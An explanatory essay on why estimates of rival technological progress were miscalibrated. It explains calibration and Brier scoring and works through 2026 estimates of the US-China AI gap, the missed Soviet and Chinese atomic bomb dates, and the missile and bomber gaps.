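# Why Public and Expert Estimates of Rival AI Progress Were Repeatedly Miscalibrated

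## What an estimate of a rival claims, and when it is miscalibrated

An estimate of a rival's progress is an outsider's judgment of how far another country or company has come with a technology. Intelligence agencies make such estimates about foreign weapons, and investors make them about competing firms. In recent years officials, researchers and journalists have made many about artificial intelligence, most often about the gap between China and the United States. The estimates matter because people act on them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recounts that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's less than cautious pace largely on wrong assessments of German and Soviet progress.

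Two estimates from 2026 differed widely. In April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had seen, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared the American lead gone. That claim was disputable even then. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire contrasted Moonshot's claim of near-parity with a joint assessment by the US and British governments. Still, the two estimates need not contradict each other, because they concern different models, three months apart, and rest on different tests.

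### Some terms from AI

The *frontier* is the set of the most capable AI models that exist at a given date. CAISI compared only models that companies had released, so its frontier excludes any stronger systems that laboratories keep private. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to score models.

An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run, because its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) are public. Outsiders who want to estimate a rival's position can therefore test the model themselves. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on rented machines, so it did not have to rely on the developer's scores.

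*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Compute is an input to a model and doesn't measure its performance, as benchmarks do. *Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Axios reported that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of doing this on an industrial scale. If a rival catches up partly through distillation, its latest model is weaker evidence of what it could build alone.

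### What "they are behind" can mean

A statement that a rival is behind may concern what the rival has, what it could build, or what it will build. It may also concern the number of units, their cost, or the date they will be ready. People switch between these claims without noticing, and an estimate can be right about one and wrong about another.

Claims about what a rival *has* are often as uncertain as predictions, even though they look like plain facts. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) gives the example of a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate (the agreed written judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question, with dissents noted). In it, the agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme, which they had to estimate even though it concerned the past.

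Claims about what a rival *could* do are harder to score. Abbot Smith, an American intelligence official who helped produce these estimates, collected examples in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969). He reports that in March 1953 the agencies judged that a Soviet test of a thermonuclear device was possible by mid-1955. The test came on 12 August 1953. Read literally, the estimate was correct, but anyone who had planned around the later date was almost two years out. Smith called the performance good or bad depending on how one looked at it. It is just as hard to score a claim that a rival could build something when the rival never does, because the claim may still have been true.

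Whether a rival *will* build something depends on its choices as well as its capability. Suppose an analyst gives an 80% chance that a rival could build a weapon by some date, and a 50% chance that it would go ahead if it could. The chance that it will build the weapon by then is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. A reader who mistakes the 80% for that chance doubles the estimate without new evidence.

When an estimate counts units, someone has to decide how large an error makes it wrong. Smith asked how to judge an estimate of 500 missiles when the true figure is 510, and how many more missiles it would take to make the estimate wrong. Cost has to be judged separately from ability. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, so the same model could be months behind in ability and ahead on price. A forecast that gives a date also has to specify what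 will happen by then. In October 1953 the agencies wrote that the Soviets could develop a surface-to-air missile of native design by 1955. Missiles based on a German design were in service around Moscow in 1955, but the next type, the SA-2, did not follow until 1958 or early 1959. Whether the agencies rated the Soviets too low or too high depends on which missile one counts.

### Who makes the estimates

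Four groups have repeatedly estimated rivals' AI progress: the public and the press, financial markets, outside experts, and people with secret or company-internal information. They have different information and often answer different questions. Investors, for instance, rarely state a probability. When American technology shares fell after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the fall reflected beliefs about both Chinese ability and future profits, which an observer has to separate.

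Even close observers can give very different estimates at the same time. In the week of Kimi K3's release, 观察者网's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026), the Chinese news site Guancha's digest of American coverage, reported two estimates. An unnamed Anthropic executive put the company's technology roughly 6 to 12 months ahead of its Chinese competitors. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the model-ranking site Arena, thought open models, especially Chinese ones, might now be only 2 to 3 months behind.

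### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the things that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely should happen. The idea also applies to statements about the present, where one checks how often they are true.

The largest public collection of such judgments by security officials appears in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which covers 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They estimated the chance that statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. These were quick survey answers based on intuition, so a formal estimate that many people have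 debated might be better calibrated.

The usual yardstick for probability forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability in forecast i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. The meteorologist Glenn Brier devised the score for rain forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he counted the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately and added them, so his figures are twice the modern ones.

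Suppose one analyst gives a 10% chance that a rival will catch up within a year, another gives 40%, and the rival catches up. The first analyst's squared error is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second's is (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36, so the second did much better on this question. If the rival had stayed behind, the errors would have been 0.01 and 0.16, and the first analyst would have done better.

Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to hedge or misreport their beliefs, and this one has that property. If an analyst believes the chance is p but reports f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). This is lowest, and therefore best, when the analyst reports p.

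A single miss says little about whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If twenty events each have a true chance of 10%, about two should occur. If two do, an analyst who said 10% every time has an average squared error of 0.09, while one who said 40% every time has 0.18. The analyst who looked worse when the one rival caught up may therefore well be the better forecaster. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that an ace on top of a well-shuffled deck does not show that the people who thought it unlikely were wrong.

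A single miss is some evidence of miscalibration. Among the officials' judgments, statements given a 10% chance came true 32% of the time, so a miss is about three times as likely from a forecaster like them as from a well-calibrated one. That should shift an opinion of the forecaster somewhat, but a single miss is conclusive only if the forecast was 0%. A run of misses is stronger evidence. If the twenty events are independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would see five or more occur only about 4% of the time. But forecasts about one rival are seldom independent, because they tend to share an assumption, and if it is wrong, many of them fail together.

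Good calibration is also not enough to make a forecast useful. If it rains on 10 days out of 100, a forecaster who says 10% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09. Another who says 50% on twenty days, ten of them wet, and 0% on the other eighty is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better score of 0.05. The difference is *resolution*, the ability to separate likely cases from unlikely ones. *How to measure metacognition* gives the Brier score as the unpredictability of the events, plus the calibration error, minus the resolution. An expert who says every year that a rival has a 10% chance of closing the gap might be well calibrated over decades but no help in the year when it happens.

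### Bias and imprecision

*Bias* is error that leans in one direction. An analyst who always places the rival a year further along than it is has a bias. An overconfident person need not be biased, because they can be too sure that some rivals are ahead and too sure that others are behind. The officials in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* were overconfident at both ends of the probability scale. They missed by 33 percentage points at the 90% mark and by 22 at the 10% mark, so they were more prone to believe false statements than to reject true ones.

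In the Cold War record that Smith assembled, the agencies both overestimated and underestimated Soviet progress. They expected Soviet jet medium bombers in 1952, but the bombers appeared in 1954. They expected a new class of submarine to carry perhaps 6 to 12 missiles, but it had 16 launch tubes.

Forecasters can correct a bias without getting better at reading the evidence. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, imagine two forecasters who are equally good at telling unstable regimes from stable ones. One sounds the alarm at slight signs and tolerates many false alarms, while the other waits and tolerates many misses. Critics who punish an agency for a miss push it towards the first habit, then punish it for false alarms and push it back, a pattern Tetlock and Mellers call "accountability ping-pong". This changes which errors the agency makes but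 doesn't improve its ability to tell the regimes apart.

*Imprecision* is a different fault, in which the wording is too loose for anyone to check. By the convention Smith describes, "probable" meant a chance of about 60 or 65%, but "possible" meant only that something was not out of the question. The estimate of 19 September 1962 on Soviet missiles in Cuba suggested, but never stated outright, that the Soviets would probably not deploy them. Robert Kennedy later remembered it as a conclusion "without reservation". Confidently worded estimates can also be imprecise. In 1995 the agencies wrote that no country beyond the major declared nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to threaten the contiguous United States or Canada within 15 years. GAO's *Analytic Soundness of Certain National Intelligence Estimates* (1996), a review by the congressional audit office, judged that certainty overstated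 and noted that nearly all the key judgments lacked a figure for how sure the agencies were.

### The selection problem

People remember surprises and forget the estimates that came true. Smith estimated that the agencies had produced 1,200 to 1,500 National Intelligence Estimates between 1950 and 1969, containing at least 25,000 separate judgments. Senator Thomas Dodd read out a short list of failures in August 1969. Ten bad errors would be a terrible record for twenty judgments but an excellent one for 25,000, so calculating an error rate requires a count of all the judgments, including the dull ones that nobody quotes.

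Tetlock and Mellers point out that once people know an outcome, they exaggerate how foreseeable it was and judge the decision by its result more than by its reasoning. Inquiries after a failure have the same two biases. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) warns that expert reviews which rely on critique alone often produce "measurably incorrect lessons learned".

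Smith tried counting everything and doubted that it would help, because he concluded that most of the judgments were so easy that even a 95% success rate would mean little, like a major league team's batting average against amateurs. His objection is fair and also applies to AI, where a forecaster could safely repeat "China will not overtake the United States this week" indefinitely. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that scores on questions of unequal difficulty are not comparable, but reply that one can compare analysts who work on similar questions. They add that four people checking one judgment a day would have kept up with the volume that Smith thought unmanageable.

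Researchers have since carried out a few systematic counts, with mixed results. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* summarises three. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts on the Middle East were underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that 199 American judgments on the spread of nuclear weapons were quite overconfident at first and better calibrated later. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that 99 American forecasts on mixed subjects were overconfident in some areas, underconfident in others, and poorly calibrated overall.

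## Assuming a rival will follow one's own path: the Soviet and Chinese atomic bombs

American intelligence agencies expected both the Soviet Union and China to take longer to build their first atomic bombs than they did. In the summer of 1949, the agencies put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. In August 1964, the agencies judged that China would not test a bomb until after the end of the year. China tested one on 16 October. Many of these estimates are now public, so readers can see where the reasoning failed.

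In each case the analysts decided how the rival would make the explosive material, then estimated when the bomb would be ready from the slowest part of that process. They filled some gaps in their evidence by *mirror-imaging*, or assuming that a rival would reason and build as they would themselves.

### The bottleneck method

A fission bomb needs either plutonium or uranium-235. A country makes plutonium by running a reactor on uranium for some months and then extracting the plutonium from the used fuel. A reactor that burns natural uranium also needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down, usually very pure graphite or heavy water. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium, so a country has to separate it from the much more common uranium-238. The usual method at the time was gaseous diffusion, which repeatedly filters a uranium gas through porous barriers.

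Henry Lowenhaupt worked on the Soviet estimates, first for the Manhattan Project and then for the CIA. In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, he recalls that the managers were engineers who were used to working out the minimum time for a job and then judging how far it would slip. The scientists under them learned to look for the "bottlenecks" on which to base such a calculation.

The analyst first picks the route the rival will probably take, then looks for its slowest stage or scarcest input. The analyst next estimates when the rival will get past that point and adds the time for the remaining work. This gives the earliest date, and adding an allowance for delays gives the most probable one. The method is attractive because an outsider can often estimate ore reserves or photograph a reactor building without knowing anything about the work inside.

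However, the rival needs only one route to succeed. If the reactor route would take until 1953 and the enrichment route until 1950, the bomb will arrive in 1950. Overlooking a route can therefore make an analyst's estimated date too late, but never too early. It can also make the estimated probability too low. Suppose a rival has a 20% chance of finishing a bomb this year through its reactor and, independently, a 30% chance through enrichment. The chance of a bomb this year is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44%, but an analyst who considers only the reactor will report 20%.

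Borrowed knowledge causes a different error. An analyst may identify the rival's route correctly but overestimate how long it will take, because the rival can skip experiments that the leader had to do. The method can also give dates that are too early if the analyst misses a difficult stage.

### The Soviet bomb

In October 1946, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates first estimated that the Soviets would reach the production stage between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) shows that the estimates became less accurate with more work. In December 1947, the CIA doubted that the Soviets would have a bomb before 1953 and was almost certain that they would not have one before 1951. By July 1948, it put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. The analysts repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the first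 Soviet test. Burr (2009) found that the office gave the mid-1953 date again on 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before President Truman announced it.

In a 1948 memorandum to President Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the CIA explained that it had relied on American, British and Canadian experience to project its information into the future.

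A report of 1 June 1947, which Lowenhaupt quotes, applied the American timetable to the Soviet program. Its analysts thought the Soviets had made only enough uranium metal for a very small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The first American bomb test followed 31 months later, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

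In fact the first Soviet research reactor had been running since 25 December 1946. Adding the 31 months that the Americans took to get from first reactor to first bomb gives late July 1949, about five weeks before the actual test. The American timeline fit this part of the Soviet project very well, and the analysts went wrong by starting the count too late, although Steury concludes that American experience did not offer a valid timeline for the Soviet project. The match may be partly luck, since the Soviets had help that the Americans had lacked but also had worse ore.

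The analysts started the count late because they thought the Soviets were short of uranium. The United States controlled nearly all the ore containing at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%. From April 1946, export controls also kept equipment such as vacuum pumps from Soviet buyers. Analysts expected this to slow the programme, much as some people later expected American controls on chip exports to hold back Chinese AI. Steury thinks this belief probably explains why the expected date slipped to 1953. Lowenhaupt doubted that anyone could tell how much the controls had delayed the Soviets, if at all, but was sure they had forced Soviet industry to make a wider range of goods.

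There was good evidence that the Soviet Union was not short of uranium. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun making metallic calcium for the Soviet Union. The order was soon 30 tons a month, and the calcium had to be of a purity that had no ordinary industrial use. American firms made only three to five tons a year for non-atomic purposes. Very pure calcium can turn uranium compounds into metal, and 30 tons was enough for about 60 tons of uranium.

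In the same June 1947 report, the analysts wrote that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. But by their estimate, which they had taken from prewar geological surveys, Soviet uranium reserves were too small to supply reactors of that size. They trusted the surveys and concluded that the programme was going badly. By then the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of.

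The most avoidable mistake was failing to question the ore estimate. When a rival orders far more of one input than it could use with its estimated supply of another, the supply estimate is probably wrong. As late as mid-1949, the Soviets had enough distilled calcium to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but the ore estimate allowed for a probable 850 tons. Lowenhaupt called this failure hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts, most of whom were scientists, may have been unused to relying on secret informants. Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained a month after the Soviet test that the agency had based its ore estimates "entirely on geologic reasoning".

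### What the Soviets borrowed, and the route they took

The CIA believed until at least 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from their spies in the Manhattan Project. Burr estimates that the spying saved them a year or two. Without it, the test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951, within the range the analysts had given. Espionage can therefore explain why the bomb came before the "earliest" date, but not why the analysts thought mid-1953 most likely.

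Analysts knew far more about the German specialists. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes how American and British intelligence tracked well over a hundred of them, largely by reading their letters home. One group, under the chemist Nikolaus Riehl, had made uranium metal for the German wartime project and was now making it in quantity at Elektrostal, near Moscow. But the analysts had settled on the lack of good ore as the Soviet bottleneck, and they thought it cancelled out whatever the Soviets gained from German help with the other stages.

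They also underestimated how early and how hard the Soviets had worked. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), written two months after the test, attributed the bomb to the project's top priority and a presumed start in 1943. According to Time magazine, a later RAND report found that Soviet atomic work had begun at about the same time as the American work, not after the war as many officials had thought.

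A second misjudgment concerned the type of reactor. The last full estimate before the test, dated 1 July 1949, circulated in the State Department with a covering note by R. Gordon Arneson. He wrote that there was definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water. If the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951, because the stock of heavy water was the "absolutely limiting factor". No one had heard even a rumour of Soviet graphite for reactors, but Arneson added that the agencies could not dismiss a graphite reactor, and they kept mid-1950 as the earliest date overall.

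The Soviets did use graphite. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, told Stalin in 1946 that they had chosen it because it was faster. The Americans already had a clue to this. Graphite reactors need purer uranium than heavy-water ones, and the Soviets had asked Bitterfeld for calcium pure enough to make it. But the Americans had learned to make very pure uranium and used it in both kinds of reactor, so their analysts drew no conclusion from the purity the Soviets requested. Lowenhaupt acknowledged this mirror-imaging when he wrote, "We assumed the Russians might well act the same way."

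### The Chinese bomb

The agencies had much better photographs of China, but again based their estimate of when the bomb would arrive on one route. *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, a special estimate of July 1963, reported what the agencies took to be a small plutonium reactor at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia. They thought it could not have started before early 1962. The fuel would need a year in the reactor, and cooling it, extracting the plutonium and building a device would take another 9 to 12 months. They therefore put the earliest possible test in early 1964, or in late 1964 or 1965 if the Chinese ran into normal difficulties.

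The agencies ruled out uranium-235 as a quick alternative. China had a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou, built with Soviet help, but the agencies calculated that its main building had at most half the floor area needed to produce weapon-grade uranium. They estimated that even "under the most advantageous circumstances" the plant would produce none before 1966, and they thought 1968 or 1969 more likely.

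Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, adds that earlier nuclear powers had all begun with plutonium, and that officials expected China to do the same. This is a looser kind of mirror-imaging, based on every previous builder of a bomb. However, the judgment about Lanzhou was technical and would have been wrong whatever other countries had done.

By August 1964, satellites had photographed a 325-foot tower at Lop Nur, in China's western desert, with bunkers and instrument sites under construction around it. CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (Special National Intelligence Estimate 13-4-64, 26 August 1964) correctly concluded that this was a nuclear test site and that it could be ready in about two months.

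The agencies now thought, however, that the Baotou reactor had started in late 1963 at the earliest. A device would take at least 18 months from then, so if Baotou was China's only source of plutonium, the first possible date was mid-1965, whereas the evidence from the test site pointed to October 1964. The agencies found it "incongruous" that China would prepare a site with no device nearly ready. They attributed this to the uneven progress of other Chinese programmes and to the remoteness of Lop Nur, which might require an early start. As with the calcium, they discounted direct signs of an advanced programme because of a limit they had calculated.

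They considered other sources of material, including a gift from abroad and a hidden reactor, perhaps in Sichuan. They noted that they had photographed only about half of the places where geography would allow a reactor. But they mentioned Lanzhou only as an unfinished plant behind schedule.

The test showed that this was a mistake. Air Force analysis of the debris showed that the device used uranium-235. In *The Chinese Test*, a State Department intelligence report written about two weeks later, Hughes (1964) admits that earlier estimates had not predicted this. Photographs from September 1963 had shown a plant that looked complete and ready to run, but analysts judged that it was not operating. Most experts also thought that its single building could not enrich uranium to weapon grade.

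Even after the test, many found it hard to believe that Lanzhou had produced the uranium-235. Hughes called the explanations that relied on Lanzhou "feasible but only just feasible", but he also found it difficult to imagine that the Soviets had supplied the uranium. In CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965), the agencies thought it most likely that Lanzhou had partly enriched the uranium and that an electromagnetic process had completed the enrichment, though no one had found a plant for that process. According to Burr, Lanzhou had in fact produced the uranium-235.

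China had also learned from others. According to the Nuclear Museum, a Soviet delegation went to Beijing in June 1958 to explain how to make a nuclear weapon. American agencies knew about much of the Soviet help, but believed that its withdrawal by 1960 had greatly delayed the programme.

### Whether the ranges were wrong

The analysts have a reasonable defence. Steury recounts that by March 1948 the CIA's field reporters said they could learn nothing useful about Soviet science. The 1946 estimate had described any forecast of the Soviet bomb as "at best educated guesswork". Early tracking of the Soviet programme also encouraged the Air Force to start watching for a test long before anyone expected one, which is how the Americans found out about the test within days. But Steury also notes that the CIA's estimates office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was about the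 Soviet bomb.

Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the error was only "a few months". He was measuring from mid-1950, the earliest date in the estimate. Senator Brian McMahon then read out the most probable date, which was almost four years too late. The test came about ten months before even the earliest date, which was meant to be cautious. Arneson had explained that because military planners used these estimates, the agencies assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly.

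The August 1964 estimate did better. The agencies judged that, on balance, China would not test a bomb until after the end of the year, which was wrong by eleven weeks. But they also wrote that they could not rule out an earlier test, and that the evidence did not allow a very confident answer. They gave no probability, so no one can score the estimate exactly. If "on balance" meant a 60% chance of no test before 1965, they gave the actual outcome a 40% chance. The squared error is then 0.36, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

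The estimate also let Secretary of State Dean Rusk warn publicly on 29 September that a test was coming, and let President Johnson say in the White House's *Statement by the President on Chinese Communist Detonation of Nuclear Devices* (1964) that the test was no surprise.

An analyst can avoid being wrong by giving a range too wide to be useful. In July 1963 the agencies wrote that they could not exclude a Chinese test "at any time", because China might have a reactor they had not found. No outcome could have proved them wrong. In late 1962 the Air Force had made a riskier forecast, dissenting from a draft estimate to predict a first test in 1963 or 1964. It was right, although one correct forecast is weak evidence of better judgment.

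The clearest error in the estimates of China's program was the 1966 date for uranium-235. The agencies had presented it as the earliest possible date even if everything went well for China, and the test showed it was wrong by more than a year. They were more careful about plutonium, writing that mid-1965 was the earliest date if Baotou was the only source, so readers could at least see which assumption to check.

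## Counting what a rival could build: the missile gap

American intelligence agencies underestimated the Soviet atomic programme in the 1940s. About ten years later they greatly overestimated the number of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In February 1960 they predicted that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 ICBM launchers by mid-1961, but the Soviets had only about four by then.

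From 1957 to 1961, many Americans believed in a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviet Union would soon have many more ICBMs than the United States. Greg Thielmann, a former intelligence official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during those years.

### The estimates from 1957 to 1961

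The agencies revised their figures several times. Some figures estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, and others how many they would build or already had.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles by mid-1960 to mid-1961, or at most a year later | Capability |
| August 1958 | 100 missiles in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or at the latest 1962 | Capability |
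| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 | Prediction |
| August 1960 | 150 launchers in mid-1961 (CIA), 50 (Army and Navy) or 200 (Air Force) | Prediction |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961 | Estimate of the present |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | Estimate of the present |
| Later count | 4 launchers in mid-1961 | Count in hindsight |

The figure of 500 comes from CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a special estimate that the agencies finished two months after the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite. They wrote that they had "selected arbitrarily" a force of 500 missiles to see whether the Soviet economy could support it. One version put the missiles on 50 trains of 110 to 120 railway cars each, at a cost of about $2.5 billion. The agencies concluded that the Soviets could afford this but had no evidence that anyone was planning it. They repeated in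 a footnote to CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (August 1958) that the numbers were not an estimate of Soviet requirements or stockpiles.

But the agencies also made the figure easy to misread. In the first conclusion of the 1957 estimate, they wrote that the Soviets would seek "a substantial ICBM capability as rapidly as possible". In a footnote on the same page, they defined a substantial operational capability as 500 missiles. A reader who put the two together would reasonably conclude that the Soviets were going to build 500.

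The 1957 estimate contained one real prediction, that the Soviets would probably have their first ten or so missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The CIA briefing paper *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957) records that the agencies had just moved this date up from 1960–1961. According to the Arms Control Association, the first Soviet ICBM went on duty in January 1960, so the agencies had reacted to a surprise by replacing a fairly good estimate with a worse one.

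In February 1960 the agencies separated what the Soviets could do from what they probably would do. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* judged that the Soviets could have 400 to 500 launchers by mid-1961 only through a crash programme, and the agencies saw no sign of one. They predicted 140 to 200 instead, and all thought more than 200 was unlikely. This was a better kind of estimate, but it was still 35 to 50 times too high.

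The fall from 500 to 140–200 also looks larger than it was, because the agencies had switched from counting missiles to counting launchers. The 500 missiles in the 1957 exercise would have had only 250 launchers, with a second missile in reserve for each, so the number of launchers fell from 250 to 140–200.

The later count appears in a once-secret CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. By that count, the Soviets had 4 launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963.

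### How the agencies went wrong

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that drafted the estimates, assessed the evidence on Soviet missiles in a briefing note of 14 February 1961, which survives in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). He was confident that the agencies detected nearly all successful test launches and could work out a missile's range, engines and likely warhead from them. But he called their evidence on how many missiles the Soviets were making, and where they were putting them, "fragmentary and equivocal".

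Kent wrote that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers. They could have waited for better evidence on a less important weapon, but they felt they could not wait on the ICBM because it was the one threat the United States had no answer to. Stoertz also thought the agencies had made numerical projections because American defence planners needed them.

The agencies therefore had to infer production from the tests. In a later National Intelligence Estimate from the CIA, they admitted that they had not established a production rate or identified any operational site beyond the test range. They believed the Soviets were mass-producing the missile because most of the tests had gone well and enough time had passed since the first ones.

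The first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, flew well but was a poor weapon. It was huge, needed a great deal of ground equipment, and used supercooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. The agencies later concluded that in about 1958 the Soviets had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile. Stoertz noted that the tests had given little hint of how hard it would be to produce and deploy the SS-6 in quantity.

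The agencies estimated how many missiles the Soviets would want partly by calculating how many it would take to damage American bomber bases and missile sites. They assumed that Soviet planners would make much the same calculation. This was mirror-imaging, although the CIA warned that the result was very sensitive to differences between American and Soviet assumptions. The CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1959–1964* added that the Soviets would probably build quickly to exploit their lead politically. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did exploit the supposed lead, but by boasting about missiles he didn't have.

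The agencies also assumed a smooth build-up. In February 1960 they expected 35 launchers in mid-1960, 140 to 200 in mid-1961, and 250 to 350 in mid-1962. The real force stayed at four for at least a year, then grew quickly once the newer missiles were ready. In a 1961 memorandum published by the State Department, officials explained that they had based the June figure of 50 to 100 launchers on their belief that the programme was "relatively steady".

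Finally, the agencies did not treat the lack of evidence for launch sites as evidence that there were few of them. Stoertz recorded that they reasoned a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not prove there was none. This was sensible while they had seen very little of the country. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights ended after the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. Day's *Of myths and missiles* describes how Air Force analysts argued that many missiles could be in areas nobody had photographed.

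A search that finds nothing is still evidence, and it becomes stronger as the search covers more ground. In June 1961 the agencies thought that the Soviets probably had 10 to 15 groups of launchers. If the agencies had searched 30% of the likely areas and would have recognised any group they saw, the chance of missing ten randomly scattered groups would have been 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The chance of missing a single group would have been 70%. Finding nothing would therefore have been about 25 times as likely with one group as with ten. The evidence would be weaker if the Soviets had deliberately built in unsearched areas, or if analysts could see a site without recognising it.

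A large programme should have left other traces. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, estimated that building 500 missiles and their sites on the expected schedule might take as many as 500,000 construction workers. By April 1960 a group from several agencies had assessed about 95 suspected launch locations. According to Bird and Bird, the group confirmed one, the test range, and rated only four of the others "possible" and none "probable".

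The agencies did learn something when expected Soviet tests did not take place. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft expected 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by the following July, but by August 1959 the Soviets had carried out only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate", and the agencies lowered their figures. But Stoertz noted that they meant to adjust the estimates gradually, and gradual changes could not correct an estimate that was so wrong.

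CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) finally acknowledged that the lack of confirmed sites might mean either that the agencies' coverage was poor or that the Soviets had built few, and that the agencies could not tell which. It still gave a figure of 50 to 100 launchers, based mainly on the agencies' "sense of the tempo of the program" and a judgment of how much they had probably missed.

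### The earlier bomber gap

The agencies had made a similar mistake with bombers a few years earlier. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, American observers counted 28 Bison heavy bombers flying past in groups. Air Force analysts assumed the Soviets had about twice as many bombers as they had shown. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a later CIA history, concludes that the Soviets had apparently flown the same ten aircraft past more than once, although the journalist Fred Kaplan calls this theory unconfirmed.

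Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, explains how the analysts then projected future bomber numbers. They estimated the floor space of the Moscow factory, assumed that it ran two shifts and would become more efficient, and added a second factory that they expected the Soviets to build. They arrived at about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. As with the missiles, the analysts estimated how much Soviet industry could produce and assumed that it would produce that much.

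CIA economists found the mistake by checking the bombers' tail numbers. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. This suggested that the factory made bombers in batches of five, rather than ten as the Air Force had assumed. Kaplan argues that when the agencies gave up the bomber forecast, they reused its figure of 500 for missiles. The matching figures give his argument some support, but the agencies themselves described the missile figure as arbitrary.

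### The armed services' dissents

The Air Force usually gave the highest estimates, and the Army and Navy the lowest. In February 1960 most agencies expected 350 to 450 launchers by mid-1963, but the Air Force expected 640, rising to 880 a year later. By August 1960 the CIA's figure for mid-1963 was 400, the Air Force's was 700, and the Army and Navy's was 200. The August estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes. According to a CIA briefing paper of May 1961, the services' estimates for mid-1961 ranged from 50 for the Army and Navy to 200 for the Air Force.

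The obvious explanation is that the services were competing for money. A high estimate of the Soviet force supported buying more bombers and missiles for the Air Force, while a low one left more of the budget for the Army and Navy. Kaplan thinks these interests shaped the estimates, and the pattern of dissents is what one would expect if he is right.

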